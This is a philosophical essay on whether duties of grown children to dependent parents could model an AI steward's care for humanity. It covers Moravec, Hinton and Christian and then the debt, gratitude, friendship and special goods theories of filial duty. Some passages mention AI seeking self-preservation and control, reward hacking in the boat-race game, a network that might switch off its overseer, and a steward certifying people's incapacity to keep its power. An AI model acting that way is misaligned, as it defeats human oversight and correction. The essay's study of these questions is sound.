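# Caring for Dependent Elderly Parents as a Model for AI Stewardship of Humanity

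## Humanity as an ageing parent: the comparison and its origins

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to far exceed people in ability, and ask what would then happen to people. One answer is that if AI outgrows the people who built it, humanity might end up in something like the position of an old parent with a capable and much stronger child. Grown children look after parents who can no longer manage alone, and many people think they ought to. An AI steward is a hypothetical AI with both the power and the task of managing human affairs for people's benefit. The comparison raises the question of whether elder care offers lessons for how such a steward should behave.

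As an argument by analogy it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Grown children owe their dependent parents a certain kind of care.
2. AI may come to stand to humanity as grown children stand to dependent parents.
3. So AI would then owe humanity that kind of care.

The duty in the first premise is a filial obligation, a moral duty that a grown child has to a parent and not to people in general. The argument is most likely to fail at the second premise, because an analogy is only as good as the similarities that matter to it, and the differences here are easy to find. Companies make AI systems mostly to sell them, and humanity is billions of people of all ages who disagree with one another, rather than a single ageing parent. Whether these differences defeat the analogy depends on its purpose, and people use it for at least three different purposes.

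The comparison can be used to argue that AI would owe people care because people made it, as a son owes his mother care because she raised him. This argument requires an account of why children owe their parents anything, and that account must also apply to a machine. The comparison can also guide an AI steward that already has the job of looking after people, perhaps because its designers gave it that job. Elder care offers a large store of experience, much of it bad, of the strong looking after people who used to run their own lives. This use doesn't depend on filial duty, since even a paid nurse can learn from how a good daughter cares for her parents. Finally, some people use the comparison to predict that AI will treat us well because it will see us as its parents. That prediction needs evidence about how AI systems come to have motives.

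People slide from one of these to another without noticing.

### Moravec's long retirement

The best-known phrase for AI as offspring is the title of *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution than the genetic kind, which suggests how a machine without human genes could count as a descendant. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) still uses the phrase, and compares AIs to descendants who leave Earth, except that AIs spread out among possible minds instead of through physical space.

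The comparison to old age came a little later. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted robots as generally competent as humans by about 2040. To support people once robots did the work, he proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the money out through the social security system, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He liked the word "pension" for these payments because, he wrote, they amounted to the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

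Why would the robots go on paying? Moravec did not rely on gratitude. People would keep the vote and robots would never get it, and the main business of voters would be to protect their retirement benefits. Legislators would write corporate law into the motives of the robot companies themselves, along the lines of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, with clauses that made law-abiding companies band together against any that went rogue. Moravec was frank that this meant keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", and thought it acceptable because engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. (The economist Robin Hanson also looks to the position of retirees, an argument that belongs with the law on protecting the old.)

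His metaphors also vary. For creatures that serve willingly, he pointed to worker insects and the self-sacrificing mothers of all species rather than to dutiful sons and daughters. He wrote that companies would use detailed models of human psychology to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". The same people are therefore pensioners with a vote in one passage and toddlers in another. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because voters have little power if the companies they tax can steer them at will.

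Moravec also doubted that old age was the right comparison. He thought existing retirement communities were "too sleepy to be a good model", since most residents had finished their life's work and were losing health and vigour. He preferred the examples of the oil-rich Gulf states and Switzerland, whose citizens were comfortable and fit. His objection poses a difficulty for the analogy, because people whom AI overtakes need not have lost any ability.

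Popular accounts were less careful. Elon University's collection of predictions quotes a 1995 *Wired* interview in which Moravec's fully automated economy lets retirement begin at birth. According to the interview's headline, also reproduced in the collection, Moravec was not worried because "the Robots Will Love Us". The 1993 paper does not support that claim, since it bases people's security on tax law and engineering.

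### Hinton's mother and baby

Since 2025 the most prominent family image for AI has cast AI as the parent and humanity as the child. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers give AI "maternal instincts". Sasha Rogelberg (2025) reported his reasoning in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. Hinton argued that any clever AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay in existence and to get more control, because both help with almost any other goal. He also argued that people cannot expect to dominate such an agent once it is much smarter than they are. He therefore looked for a case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, and found only a baby and its mother.

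Hinton explained the mechanism to Jany Hejuan Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025). He said that evolution did a great deal to make mothers care about their babies. A mother cannot bear the sound of crying, and her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby. Developers would have to build such care into AI. Hinton argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would then keep this care, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they can see that the baby would suffer. If one AI mother turned on humanity, he said, only the other AI mothers could restrain her. Hinton said he had held the view for only a few months and had not read all the literature.

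*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) records that Hinton repeated the comparison in his Vienna Gödel Lecture, which TU Wien Informatics dates to 23 October (*Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). A columnist at TechCentral.ie called the image sexist for assuming that care is feminine, and quoted Hinton's remark that an assistant is someone you can fire, but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton meant this as a recommendation, but someone thinking about old people would take it as a warning, because a competent old person can dismiss a carer, and much of their safety may depend on being able to.

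The main difference between casting humanity as a child and as an ageing parent is that we expect a child to grow into independence. A mother whose healthy son still cannot dress himself at thirty has gone wrong somewhere, but nobody expects a father of eighty-five to become more independent. A forum post, *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, bases its image of AI as a parent on growth. The AI gives support, withdraws it as humanity becomes more competent, and lets humanity make small mistakes on the way to maturity. The post rejects the image of AI as the child because children replace their parents, which makes our displacement look inevitable. This is a fair objection to using the comparison as a forecast, but it has less force against using it as a guide to conduct, since one can learn how to treat an old man well without wanting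 him to die.

The baby that represents humanity in Hinton's comparison may never grow up. He told Zhao that mothers want a disabled child to do as well as it can, even if it will never be as smart as they are. One of his slides at a 2026 Toronto conference described AI as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. A permanent dependant with limited potential is more like an ageing parent than like most babies.

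Even so, a baby differs from an elderly parent in having no past. It has made no decisions, owns nothing and has never been in charge of anyone, so its mother may shape its values, and has to. An old man has decades of commitments behind him, and a daughter who tried to reform his values would be overstepping. Humanity also has a past, so a steward modelled on the daughter would be accountable to what people already were before they needed help. Neither Moravec nor Hinton draws this conclusion, but it is the best reason for taking the filial image seriously alongside the maternal one.

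### Care as a direction for alignment research

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) argues that research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, has been moving in stages towards a caregiving relationship.

In classical reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. The human sets the incentives, like a boss, but systems find loopholes in them. OpenAI trained one system to play a boat-racing game with points as its reward, and it left the course and kept circling a harbour to collect items that reappeared. Christian notes that parents who pay children for good behaviour meet the same problem, but in a family the carer sets the incentives, and only as a temporary tactic.

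In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches what a person does, infers the reward function that would explain it, and adopts that goal. Stanford researchers used the method to teach a model helicopter stunts from expert pilots' demonstrations. Christian sees the first real trace of care in this method, because the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one instead of imposing its own. But by default the method covers only what a person can at least roughly demonstrate, so it is a poor fit for an old woman who can no longer stand up unaided.

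In the third stage, people provide only judgements. In a 2017 project by DeepMind and OpenAI, a person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices over about an hour, the robot could do backflips that nobody had specified or demonstrated. Developers later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to chatbots. Christian observes that it gives each user what a focus group would approve of, which makes the care rather impersonal.

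None of this amounts to good care yet, and Christian offers two tests for what is missing. First, care must empower people, including to look after one another and to stop needing the carer. His example of failure is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine meets every bodily need of people who live alone in small rooms and have lost the ability to support each other. Second, a carer must sometimes refuse people's wishes, which is in tension with the first test. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automated nursery grants children every wish, and their wishes become murderous.

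Christian lists several possible grounds on which a carer may refuse: the carer has preferences of her own, the child's future self will be grateful, some of the child's goals rank above others, or there is an objective fact about what is good for the child. Parents ordinarily rely most on the child's future gratitude, but this ground fits old age worst. A man with advancing dementia may never recover the judgement needed to thank anyone. His carers can instead consider what his former self would have wanted, but this raises problems that don't arise with a child.

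Christian sees part of this. Late-life care, and hospice care above all, cannot aim at independence as raising a child does. He thinks it keeps some of the same spirit because the carer prepares the person for an experience of their own, even if that experience is death. This is true of good hospices, but it is harder to check than whether a child has learned to tie her shoes. For an old person, the first test should probably be more modest, namely whether the help leaves her doing as much for herself as she still can and wants to.

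### The evolutionary objection

The most direct criticism of the parent comparison concerns whether AI will care for people, not whether it should. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the hope for such care misplaced. Almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young grow up to care for their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates.

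Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans acquired this trait through particular circumstances. Big brains led to long childhoods and heavy parental investment. Group life helped with defence, hunting and learning, and older children could help raise younger ones. Old people could still mind grandchildren and pass on what they knew, so families that kept their old alive did better. None of these circumstances is likely to hold in gradient descent, the method developers use to produce AI systems, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. Nor do Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to acquire the trait from training on human writing. Michael Anissimov had made the general point years earlier, in a reply quoted on the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* page, that a huge range of possible minds might lack any motive to care about us.

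The objection seems right as a reply to the forecast. "It will love us because we made it" includes no mechanism, and AI lacks the one that worked in humans. Balogh supports this with a small formal result showing that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people it affects, then changing which outcomes count as harmful makes no difference to how it learns. Care therefore has to come from another source, and in Balogh's tiny simulated world, where people ask for water, a "mother" network provides it by training a "child" network before the child leaves. The child learns to care for the thirsty people but not for its mother, and Balogh works out when the child would benefit from switching her off. The objection is compatible with care that engineers install, which is why Hinton can accept most of it.

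Yudkowsky and Soares also raise a serious objection to building care into an AI. They argue that an AI with something like filial feeling would probably have a distorted version of it, just as natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce but produced creatures who care about other things. Such an AI might preserve people unchanged, keep them alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation modestly comfortable.

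This point doesn't weaken the guide, and in a way it shows why one is needed. Whether a daughter should respect her father's refusal of treatment does not depend on how many primates look after their parents. Recognising that keeping someone alive against his will is a distortion of care already requires a standard of what care is, which families, doctors and courts have had to work out in detail.

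### A daughter and her father

Take an invented but ordinary case. Daniel is eighty-two, a widower with dementia, and his daughter Ruth manages most of his affairs.

Daniel can still decide what to eat and whether his brother may visit. On a good morning he can follow a conversation about a flu vaccine and give a sensible answer. He cannot keep the terms of a house sale in mind long enough to compare them. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made, so Daniel has it for food and visits, sometimes for the vaccine, and not for the house sale. Saying that he has simply "lost capacity" would be wrong, and could help someone who wanted to get the house from him.

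When Daniel has to give up the house, Ruth decides for him as his surrogate, a person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. Daniel gave her some guidance at seventy-six, when he wrote that he did not want a feeding tube if he ever became unable to decide such things. This is an advance directive, a set of instructions that a person gives while he has capacity, to apply if he later loses it. Daniel's directive does not cover the vaccine or let Ruth overrule him about his brother.

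Ruth also controls his bank account, which makes her a fiduciary, someone legally required to use entrusted power for another person's benefit and not her own. She may pay his heating bill from the account, but she may not quietly use it to repair her own roof, even if she feels sure he would not mind.

Christian's two tests apply in this house every day. Ruth labels the kitchen cupboards so Daniel can keep making his own breakfast, and she has taken away the car keys.

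If an AI steward were ever in Ruth's position, people could ask it the same questions about which decisions they can still make, whose earlier instructions count, and who benefits from the money. None of the writers above carries the comparison this far, and it is weaker when it comes to outside checks. A doctor with no interest in the house can examine Daniel, and a judge can remove Ruth, but a steward with better judgement than every doctor and judge might end up certifying the incapacity that gave it the job.

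## Debt and gratitude: do children owe their parents for raising them?

Most people would think badly of Ruth if she stopped looking after Daniel. In *Filial duty*, Simon Keller (2007) describes an extreme case in which a rich son cannot be bothered to help his lonely, poor and loving parents, although they did all they could for him. It is hard not to disapprove of this son, and even harder to explain why. Ruth did not choose her father or make any agreement with him, and as a small child she could not have refused what he gave her. If nobody can say why she owes him care, it is hard to see why a machine would owe any to the people who made it.

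### The debt account

People often answer in the language of debt. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that parents who "protected the weakness of our infancy" may claim our protection when they are old and infirm, a passage that Sungwoo Um (2019), in *The Virtues of Intimate Relationships*, quotes as an explicit statement of the view. Set out as an argument, it runs:

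1. Parents invest money, time and effort in raising a child.
2. Investing in a child's upbringing creates a debt.
3. People must repay their debts unless the creditor releases them.
4. So grown children must repay their parents, unless the parents release them.

In *Why You Should Be Nice To Your Parents*, Brynn Welch (2012) reports knowing of nobody who has defended the debt account in this bare form. Confucius, Aristotle and Aquinas all spoke of debts to parents, but they meant that children owe gratitude, respect or piety. Jan Narveson came closer in 1987 by arguing that children should repay their parents because repayment keeps it rational for parents to make sacrifices for their children. Welch still thinks critics dismiss the bare account too quickly.

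Few would deny that parents invest in their children, but some odd things count as investment. Welch points out that coaching a small girl for televised beauty pageants is as large an investment as private schooling if it costs the same, even if her parents mainly wanted to be on television themselves.

It is much less clear that investing in a child creates a debt. Suppose a lender forces cash on a woman and comes back some sixteen years later to collect. She owes him nothing, and critics say that children are in the same position. They also point out that parents have a duty to feed and clothe their children. Norman Daniels, whom Welch quotes, holds that if someone has a duty to give me a good, I don't thereby acquire an obligation to return it.

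Welch replies with the example of a man who collapses at work and wakes up in a hospital. He owes money for his treatment, even though he never asked for it and the hospital had a duty to provide it. Mark Wicclair makes a related point with twins whose parents pay for violin lessons. Mindy loves the lessons, and it would be disingenuous of her to say that she owes nothing because she never asked for them. Her sister Sarah has a better excuse, because her parents made her play against her will.

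These examples show that a benefit can create a debt even if nobody requested it and the giver had a duty to provide it, but they do not show that raising a child creates one. People know that hospitals charge for care, whereas parents do not normally present meals as something to be repaid later. Parents also created the needs they meet, and a hospital could hardly charge the man for treating injuries that its own ambulance had caused.

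The debt account has stranger results when the parents need nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* gives the example of multibillionaires who spend $200,000 on their daughter's education. On the debt account, she owes them $200,000, even though they would scarcely notice the money. If she becomes a schoolteacher and can't afford to repay them, she has defaulted and still owes the full amount. Welch allows that the account might permit interest, and at 3 per cent a year the debt would pass $650,000 after forty years, around when her parents grow old.

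Suppose a cleaner could spend only $40,000 on raising her son and, at eighty, needs nursing that costs $100,000. If he owes her what she spent, his debt is $40,000. Once he has paid it, he may stop helping, even if he is rich and she still cannot get out of bed.

A defender could say instead that the cleaner gave what she could afford when her son needed it, so he repays her by giving what he can afford when she needs it. This fits both families much better, but the debt is no longer much like a loan, because the amount owed now depends on the mother's need and the son's means.

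The best defence of the account gives up most of its territory. Welch revises it so that a child owes repayment only for what she voluntarily accepted on the understanding that she would repay it. A daughter who loses her job at thirty, moves home and borrows money from her parents must pay it back, but she owes nothing for baby food. It also seems right that she still owes the money if she and her parents later fall out, since a quarrel doesn't cancel a loan between friends either. (Jane English draws the line elsewhere, between favours, which create debts, and acts of friendship, which do not.)

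This version works well as an account of loans, but as Welch says, it is really a theory of promises, and the daughter would owe a bank in the same way. On this view, her parents have a claim on her as creditors, not because they raised her. Some of what they gave her also could not be priced. P. J. Ivanhoe, whom Um discusses, observes that parents help form a child's character and abilities, which the child can never do for them.

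### The gratitude account

Fred Berger (1975) and Claudia Card (1988) provide most of the basis for a different answer. Gratitude, in Berger's words, "does not consist in the requital of benefits but in a response to benevolence". I owe you gratitude if you meant to benefit me and did it for my sake, but not if you helped me by accident or ran my errands so that I would have to run yours. A failed attempt to help may still deserve thanks, but not always. Few patients would feel that they owed anything to a well-meaning but incompetent doctor who needlessly amputated their leg, an example Welch credits to Daniel Hausman.

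Someone can owe gratitude without anybody having a right to it. A swimmer who risks her life to save a drowning man may fairly feel mistreated if he walks off without a word, but she cannot make him thank her. As Card puts it, "Being obligated does not imply that others are free to pull strings." (Whether the law should pull them anyway is a matter for the statutes on supporting parents.)

Gratitude also has no fixed amount. Wicclair notes that a debt roughly matches the benefit received, and that people can say fairly precisely what is owed and tell when someone has repaid it. None of this is true of gratitude. Card compares owing gratitude to keeping something safe for a person without knowing when or whether he will come back for it. Acting on gratitude also tends to bring people closer, whereas repaying a loan ends the dealings between borrower and lender.

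What gratitude requires depends on the people involved. According to Berger, gratitude is meant to show that you recognise what the giver did for you and do not value him merely as a source of benefits. The billionaires' daughter can show this through attention and affection, without raising $200,000. The cleaner's son can hardly show it if he leaves his mother without a nurse he could easily afford. Berger also says that gratitude can't require anyone to give up broad control over her own life, and he calls it "pathological" to spend one's life satisfying a benefactor's whims. Parents who use their past help to control a grown child's life have stopped treating her as an independent person.

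The gratitude account handles the debt account's problems fairly well. People are often kind without being asked, so it need not matter that a baby requested nothing, though Michael Slote finds it hard to believe that anyone has a duty to show gratitude for benefits she never requested. Card adds that a giver, however generous, is not truly benevolent if he disregards whether the other person is willing to become obligated, a condition that will matter for machines.

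The parents' duty to provide is less of an obstacle to gratitude too, because a father can have a duty to feed his son and still do it out of love. Jeffrey Blustein concludes that children can owe gratitude for things their parents had to do. Um disagrees about what the gratitude is for. If a lifeguard swims out among sharks to rescue a swimmer, she has probably done more than her duty required, and the swimmer thanks her for the extra. Similarly, a son thanks his father for his love, not for doing his duty. Um's correction is fair, but it makes little practical difference in families where children received both food and love.

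### Keller's objections

Keller doubts that filial duty comes from gratitude. His first example is a mother facing a difficult medical procedure. In his view, her daughter should be there because her mother needs or wants her, whether or not her mother takes the visit as thanks. The daughter should come even if her mother is losing her mental powers and cannot connect the visit with anything she once did.

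Welch replies that gratitude does not require the benefactor to be aware of it. People can be grateful to the dead, and a student can honour an anonymous donor by making good use of a scholarship. On this view, the mother's need makes the visit a fitting way to show gratitude. That seems right, and it matters for Ruth, whose father may one day not know who she is.

Another objection is that gratitude seems to depend on how much the helper sacrificed. Suppose two friends help you move house. One enjoys packing and had nothing else to do that day, while the other hates it and cancelled an important meeting. You seem to owe the second friend more thanks. If filial duty worked like this, children who were easy to raise would owe their parents less care, which Keller finds odd. Welch answers that gratitude recognises a person who acted for your sake, and that this is not a matter of degree. Her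 answer is slightly too simple, because people do feel more grateful for a kindness that required sacrifice, and Welch concedes in a note that a greater sacrifice may be further evidence of benevolence. A better reply is that sacrifice is only one sign of how much someone cared, so a father who enjoyed every bedtime story may have cared just as much as one who was exhausted by them.

Keller also thinks that duties to parents are open-ended and can be very demanding, whereas a card or some flowers is usually enough to show gratitude. Welch thinks this is Keller's weakest point, since looking after someone who once looked after you is an obvious way to show gratitude, and neither Berger nor Card claims that a single gesture is enough.

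She makes a more damaging complaint herself, which is that the account rules out the extremes but gives a daughter almost no guidance between them. It might require a warm letter, ten years of nursing or only a certain feeling. *A Theory of Filial Obligations* (Welch, 2012) therefore argues that grown children should express their gratitude by meeting their parents' needs, and borrows from Keller's theory of special goods to do so.

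### Could an AI owe its makers anything?

Berger, Card and Wicclair were writing about people, so applying their ideas to AI extends their work and requires two assumptions that nobody needs to state about a daughter. The first is that people can benefit the AI, which means that things can go better or worse for it. The second is that the AI can have duties, which means that it can understand a reason for acting and act on it.

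Something can meet one condition without meeting the other. A newborn can benefit from care but has no duties, while a company has legal duties but feels no pleasure or pain. An AI might run a city's hospitals very well even if nothing mattered to it, in which case nobody could have done it a kindness.

In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) expects that developers may soon produce AI systems that could, for all anyone knows, be persons or fall far short of it. It would be just as uncertain whether such a system could owe anyone gratitude. Even a sound argument that it did would not make it behave well because, as the If Anyone Builds It website notes, an AI could understand filial responsibility perfectly and still care about something else.

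Suppose, though, that an AI meets both conditions. The debt account doesn't depend on the makers' motives, so a company that trained a system purely for profit might still be owed something for its investment. But no system asked for its training or agreed to give anything in return. A defender could say that it would have agreed, as Mindy would have agreed to her violin lessons. However, training also shapes what a system wants, so its makers could have produced that agreement themselves.

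The larger difficulty is that a system would owe such a debt to the company and its investors, because they put up the money. It would have repaid the debt once it earned back its costs, perhaps long before anyone needed a steward. Narveson's argument from incentives doesn't help either, since companies that can sell a system's services already have a reason to build it.

Gratitude has no such cut-off, but whether it is owed depends on the motives of the parents or developers. Berger's examples include fictional parents who give a child many advantages to protect the family's social position. The child may feel grateful but does not owe them gratitude. A system that a company builds mainly to sell is in much the same situation.

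Motives are usually mixed, as Welch says of parents, and an engineer might sincerely want a system to fare well. One sign would be that she did things for its sake that hurt the product, such as dropping a profitable kind of training because she believed it distressed the system. If she did, and the system really had interests, it could owe her gratitude for those acts.

### The child conceived as a carer

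Some human parents have also had children for their own purposes. A couple might have a daughter because they want somebody to nurse them in old age. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry describes Welch's view that a child has no obligation of gratitude if her parents provided for her in the expectation of repayment, or came to treat her merely as a means. On that view, the daughter owes them nothing for conceiving her.

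How her parents raise her also affects what she owes them. If they come to love her, and sit up with her through a fever because they cannot bear to see her suffer, she can owe them gratitude for that. She owes much less if they go on treating her as their future nurse, choose her school because it is close to the house, and discourage her from marrying.

The hopeful version is harder to tell about an AI. Ordinary training gives a system its abilities and fits it for its use in the same process, and includes nothing like a parent sitting up at night with a feverish child. People will probably do things for the system's own sake only if they set out to.

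Unlike the couple, an AI company could also design the carer to want the job. Moravec thought that robots' enjoyment of their role made their servitude acceptable. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about the temptation to create human-grade AI with a built-in desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

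Card's condition also weakens the case that an AI owes its makers gratitude. Makers who train an AI to be willing to serve have not respected anyone's willingness to become obligated, so they are in a poor position to ask for thanks. They could also train the AI to feel grateful, but that feeling would not show that it owed them gratitude.

The comparison with parents may even mean that an AI's makers owe it something. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that if people created a being like us in every morally relevant way, they would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child. Anyone who claims a parent's rights over such a being would first have to accept a parent's duties to it.

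### Which people would it owe?

Even within families, creating someone is not enough to be owed gratitude, so having made an AI would not be enough either. Um borrows Amy Mullin's idea of a social parent, someone who has a long relationship with a child, accepts responsibility for the child's health and development, and acts at least partly for the sake of that development. A foster mother can qualify, while a biological father who has not seen his son for decades does not. For an AI, the closest equivalent would be the few people who train and correct it, if they care how it turns out for its own sake. Welch leaves open whether people can owe gratitude to institutions, so a company might also qualify, but only if it makes sense to call the company benevolent.

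The people who wrote the training data are far more numerous, and a language model could not exist without them. Most of them never meant to help it. A woman who posted soup recipes in 2009 was writing for other cooks, and she might have kept them to herself if she had known where they would end up. Welch holds that nobody owes gratitude for an accidental benefit. The anonymous scholarship donor is different because he means to help someone like the student, even though he never meets her. A writer who published essays in the hope that future AIs would learn something good from them would be more like the donor.

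Everyone else, including babies and people who have never written anything online, has neither invested in an AI nor done it a kindness, so neither account gives the AI a reason to look after them.

Gratitude to one person may indirectly give an AI a reason to help others. Welch suggests that a scholarship student could show her gratitude by setting up a similar fund for other people. Similarly, an AI grateful to one of its trainers might honour her by caring for the people she cares about, who might include everybody. But a newborn's claim on the AI would then depend on the trainer's sympathies. If she cared only about her own country, the AI's gratitude to her would give it no reason to help a child born elsewhere.

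## Friendship and special goods: duties in a relationship nobody chose

Debt and gratitude are both responses to what parents did for a child. A woman who drives two hours every Sunday to see her mother would probably give a simpler reason, that she loves her. In 1979 the philosopher Jane English based a theory of filial obligation on that reason. She said that grown children owe their parents "nothing", an answer Claudia Mills calls startling in *Duties to Aging Parents*.

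In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (reprinted in 1992), English argues that grown children have duties to their parents. These are the duties of friends, and they come from the love between parent and child. She opposes philosophers who say "owe" wherever there is a duty, because she thinks talk of debt suits some dealings between people but not love.

### Favours and friendly acts

English explains the difference with two neighbours, Max and Nina. Max asks Nina to take in his mail while he is on holiday. If she does, she has done him a favour, which English defines as taking on a burden at someone's request, and he owes her one in return unless returning it would be unreasonably hard. Suppose instead that Nina mows his lawn without being asked. If she later goes away and wants her own lawn mown, Max ought to do it, but not as repayment. Friends give what they can and accept what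 they need without keeping a tally, and most people would be uneasy about a friend who kept one.

Raising a child is mostly like mowing a neighbour's lawn without being asked, in that it creates no debt to repay. What a daughter should do for her parents depends instead on what each of them needs and can give, and on how much of a friendship they still have. If her parents are billionaires, for example, she should phone and visit them but need not send money.

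The distinction between favours and friendly acts is less clear than it looks. As Welch applies it, a daughter who asks her mother to pay for university has received a favour and must repay it, but she owes nothing if her mother offers first. Two sisters could then have different duties because one was too shy to ask. Chenyang Li objects that people can do favours nobody requested, in which case much of what parents do would count as favours. Claudia Card points out that parents have often provided for children in the expectation of support later, so the parents English describes, who expect nothing back, are not typical of the past. Even in loving families, people keep some track of who does what, and a sister who has done all the driving for five years will eventually notice that the others haven't helped.

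### When the friendship is over

English accepts that the duties end when the friendship does. She even suggests that repaying a former friend might show a lack of respect for the friendship.

Suppose a son has hardly spoken to his father for ten years. They disagreed about politics, bored each other and lived far apart, but there was no cruelty or great quarrel. The father is a decent man who can no longer climb his own stairs. On English's account, the son has no filial duty to help him, only whatever duty anyone has to an old man in difficulty.

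Keller finds this unbelievable. People can explain that they and an old friend took different paths, but that explanation doesn't excuse failing to look after one's parents. He writes that a grown child is "stuck" with filial duties and cannot drift out of them.

Nicholas Dixon, who defends the friendship account, replies that English was wrong about friendship, because duties can continue after a deep friendship ends, out of respect for the friend, for the friendship and for oneself. If someone treats a close friend of twenty years as a stranger as soon as the friendship ends, other people may doubt that he ever cared much. The son therefore has some residual duty to his father, which would plausibly include helping him find a ground-floor flat and less plausibly include years of nursing.

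The friendship account handles abusive parents better than the debt account does. On the debt account, a woman whose mother beat her throughout her childhood may still owe her money if the mother also paid for a good school. English can say that without a loving relationship there is no duty, and Dixon agrees that unforgivable behaviour can reduce the residual duties to nothing. If the mother changes and the two become close when the daughter is fifty, new duties could begin, but the daughter has no duty under the friendship account to try to become close.

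The hardest case is a daughter who is close to her healthy parents, sees her mother's first falls, and stops answering the telephone so that no relationship will be left by the time the nursing starts. English concedes that she then has no filial duties. Welch defends the friendship account better by arguing that the daughter broke her duties when she cut off contact. Someone who drops her best friend to avoid listening to her talk about a coming divorce has already failed as a friend.

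It is unclear what she owes her parents now. Dixon says that a cold child of loving parents owes them gratitude, just as she would owe it to a very generous stranger. He regards such cases as rare exceptions that do not damage his account. Welch answers that critics doubted whether friendship could explain why the daughter still owes her parents anything, not whether people could blame her, and that Dixon has to appeal to gratitude to explain it. This seems right, and Dixon's reliance on gratitude may extend beyond the rare cases. Residual duties also depend on what happened years ago, so his theory depends on the parents' record almost as much as the gratitude account does.

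### Can parents and children be friends?

Joseph Kupfer thinks that parents and children cannot be true friends and should not try to be. Friends need to be equally able to choose by their own values within the friendship, or one will make most of the decisions and the other will come to depend on her. Parents and children start out unequal because a mother forms her child's character, while the child may change her mother's life but does not form her character. Kupfer expects the inequality to last because the child grows up thinking of herself as the one with less say, and her habits of deference persist. A surgeon who gives orders at work may still find it hard to contradict her father. Friends also bring separate histories to each other, which a parent and child cannot do. Kupfer thinks the closeness of their shared history makes the relationship uniquely fulfilling, so he does not regret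 that it falls short of friendship.

Dixon replies with the example of a friendship between a woman who uses a wheelchair and a woman who does not. One gives more physical help than the other, but she may get at least as much back in company and conversation, and nobody would deny that they are friends. Welch, crediting Card, points out that the comparison is imperfect because a parent of a young child has authority as well as greater ability, while the woman who can walk has no authority over her friend. Jeffrey Blustein answers that friendship becomes possible if parents give up this authority as the child grows.

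Old age often reverses Kupfer's inequality. Ruth controls Daniel's bank account and has taken away his car keys, so he is now the one who may get out of the habit of objecting. For them to remain friends, she has to do what Blustein asks of parents and treat him as an equal wherever she still can.

Dixon is willing to rename his model if critics insist that a parent is not a friend. Diane Jeske's *Filial Duties* does not need the comparison with friendship. She argues that our most significant obligations to our parents come from intimacy, if we have it, although we may also have duties of gratitude. She rejects theories that make parenthood itself part of the fundamental ground of these obligations. On her view, a stepfather who has been close to a woman for thirty years could have as strong a claim on her as a biological father. Kupfer's objection does not work against this view, since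 people can be intimate without being equals. The son who drifted away is still a problem, because he and his father are no longer intimate, so his duty to help would again have to come from gratitude.

Intimacy can also be hard to weigh against other things. Jeske, in another chapter called *Filial duties*, applies the gratitude, friendship and special goods accounts to the film *Music Box*, in which a lawyer defends her father against charges of wartime atrocities. A man can be a loving father and still have done terrible things to other people, and his daughter cannot work out from her closeness to him how far she should go to defend him.

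### Keller's special goods

Keller thinks these theories are wrong to start from a duty we already understand, such as repaying a loan or helping a friend, and try to fit parents into it, because few people have any other relationship like the one with their parents. He starts instead from what that relationship can provide. A special good is a benefit that a parent or child can get from nobody, or almost nobody, except each other. A generic good is one they could easily get elsewhere. A lift to the shops is generic because a taxi would do, but a phone call from a son is a special good for a mother who misses him, since she wants to hear from him in particular.

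On Keller's account, a grown child has a duty to provide a special good when her parent needs it, she can provide it, and the parent has provided special goods to her or still does. The duty is open-ended, as Keller wanted, since a mother who had a visit last month may need another one now. It does not extend to choosing a career or religion to please one's parents, but it can be expensive. An old man can get nursing without his daughter if the state pays for it, but if the state does not, she may be the only person who would, and nursing then becomes a special good. She could therefore owe her father more if they moved to a country where the state does not pay for nursing.

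Cameron Fenton, in *A Complete Special Goods Theory of Filial Obligations*, points out that special goods theories must explain which goods only the parent-child relationship can provide, and why being able to provide them creates a duty. Fenton argues that some forms of love, purpose and fun exist only between parents and children, and that a duty of beneficence, or doing good to others, requires children to provide them. Filial duty is then an application of a more general duty. Welch objects that any theory based on ability alone is really a theory of charity, since a stranger may be better able to help than the daughter. Fenton would have to reply that no stranger can supply a daughter's visit. That answers the objection for visits but not for nursing bills, which a rich stranger could pay just as well.

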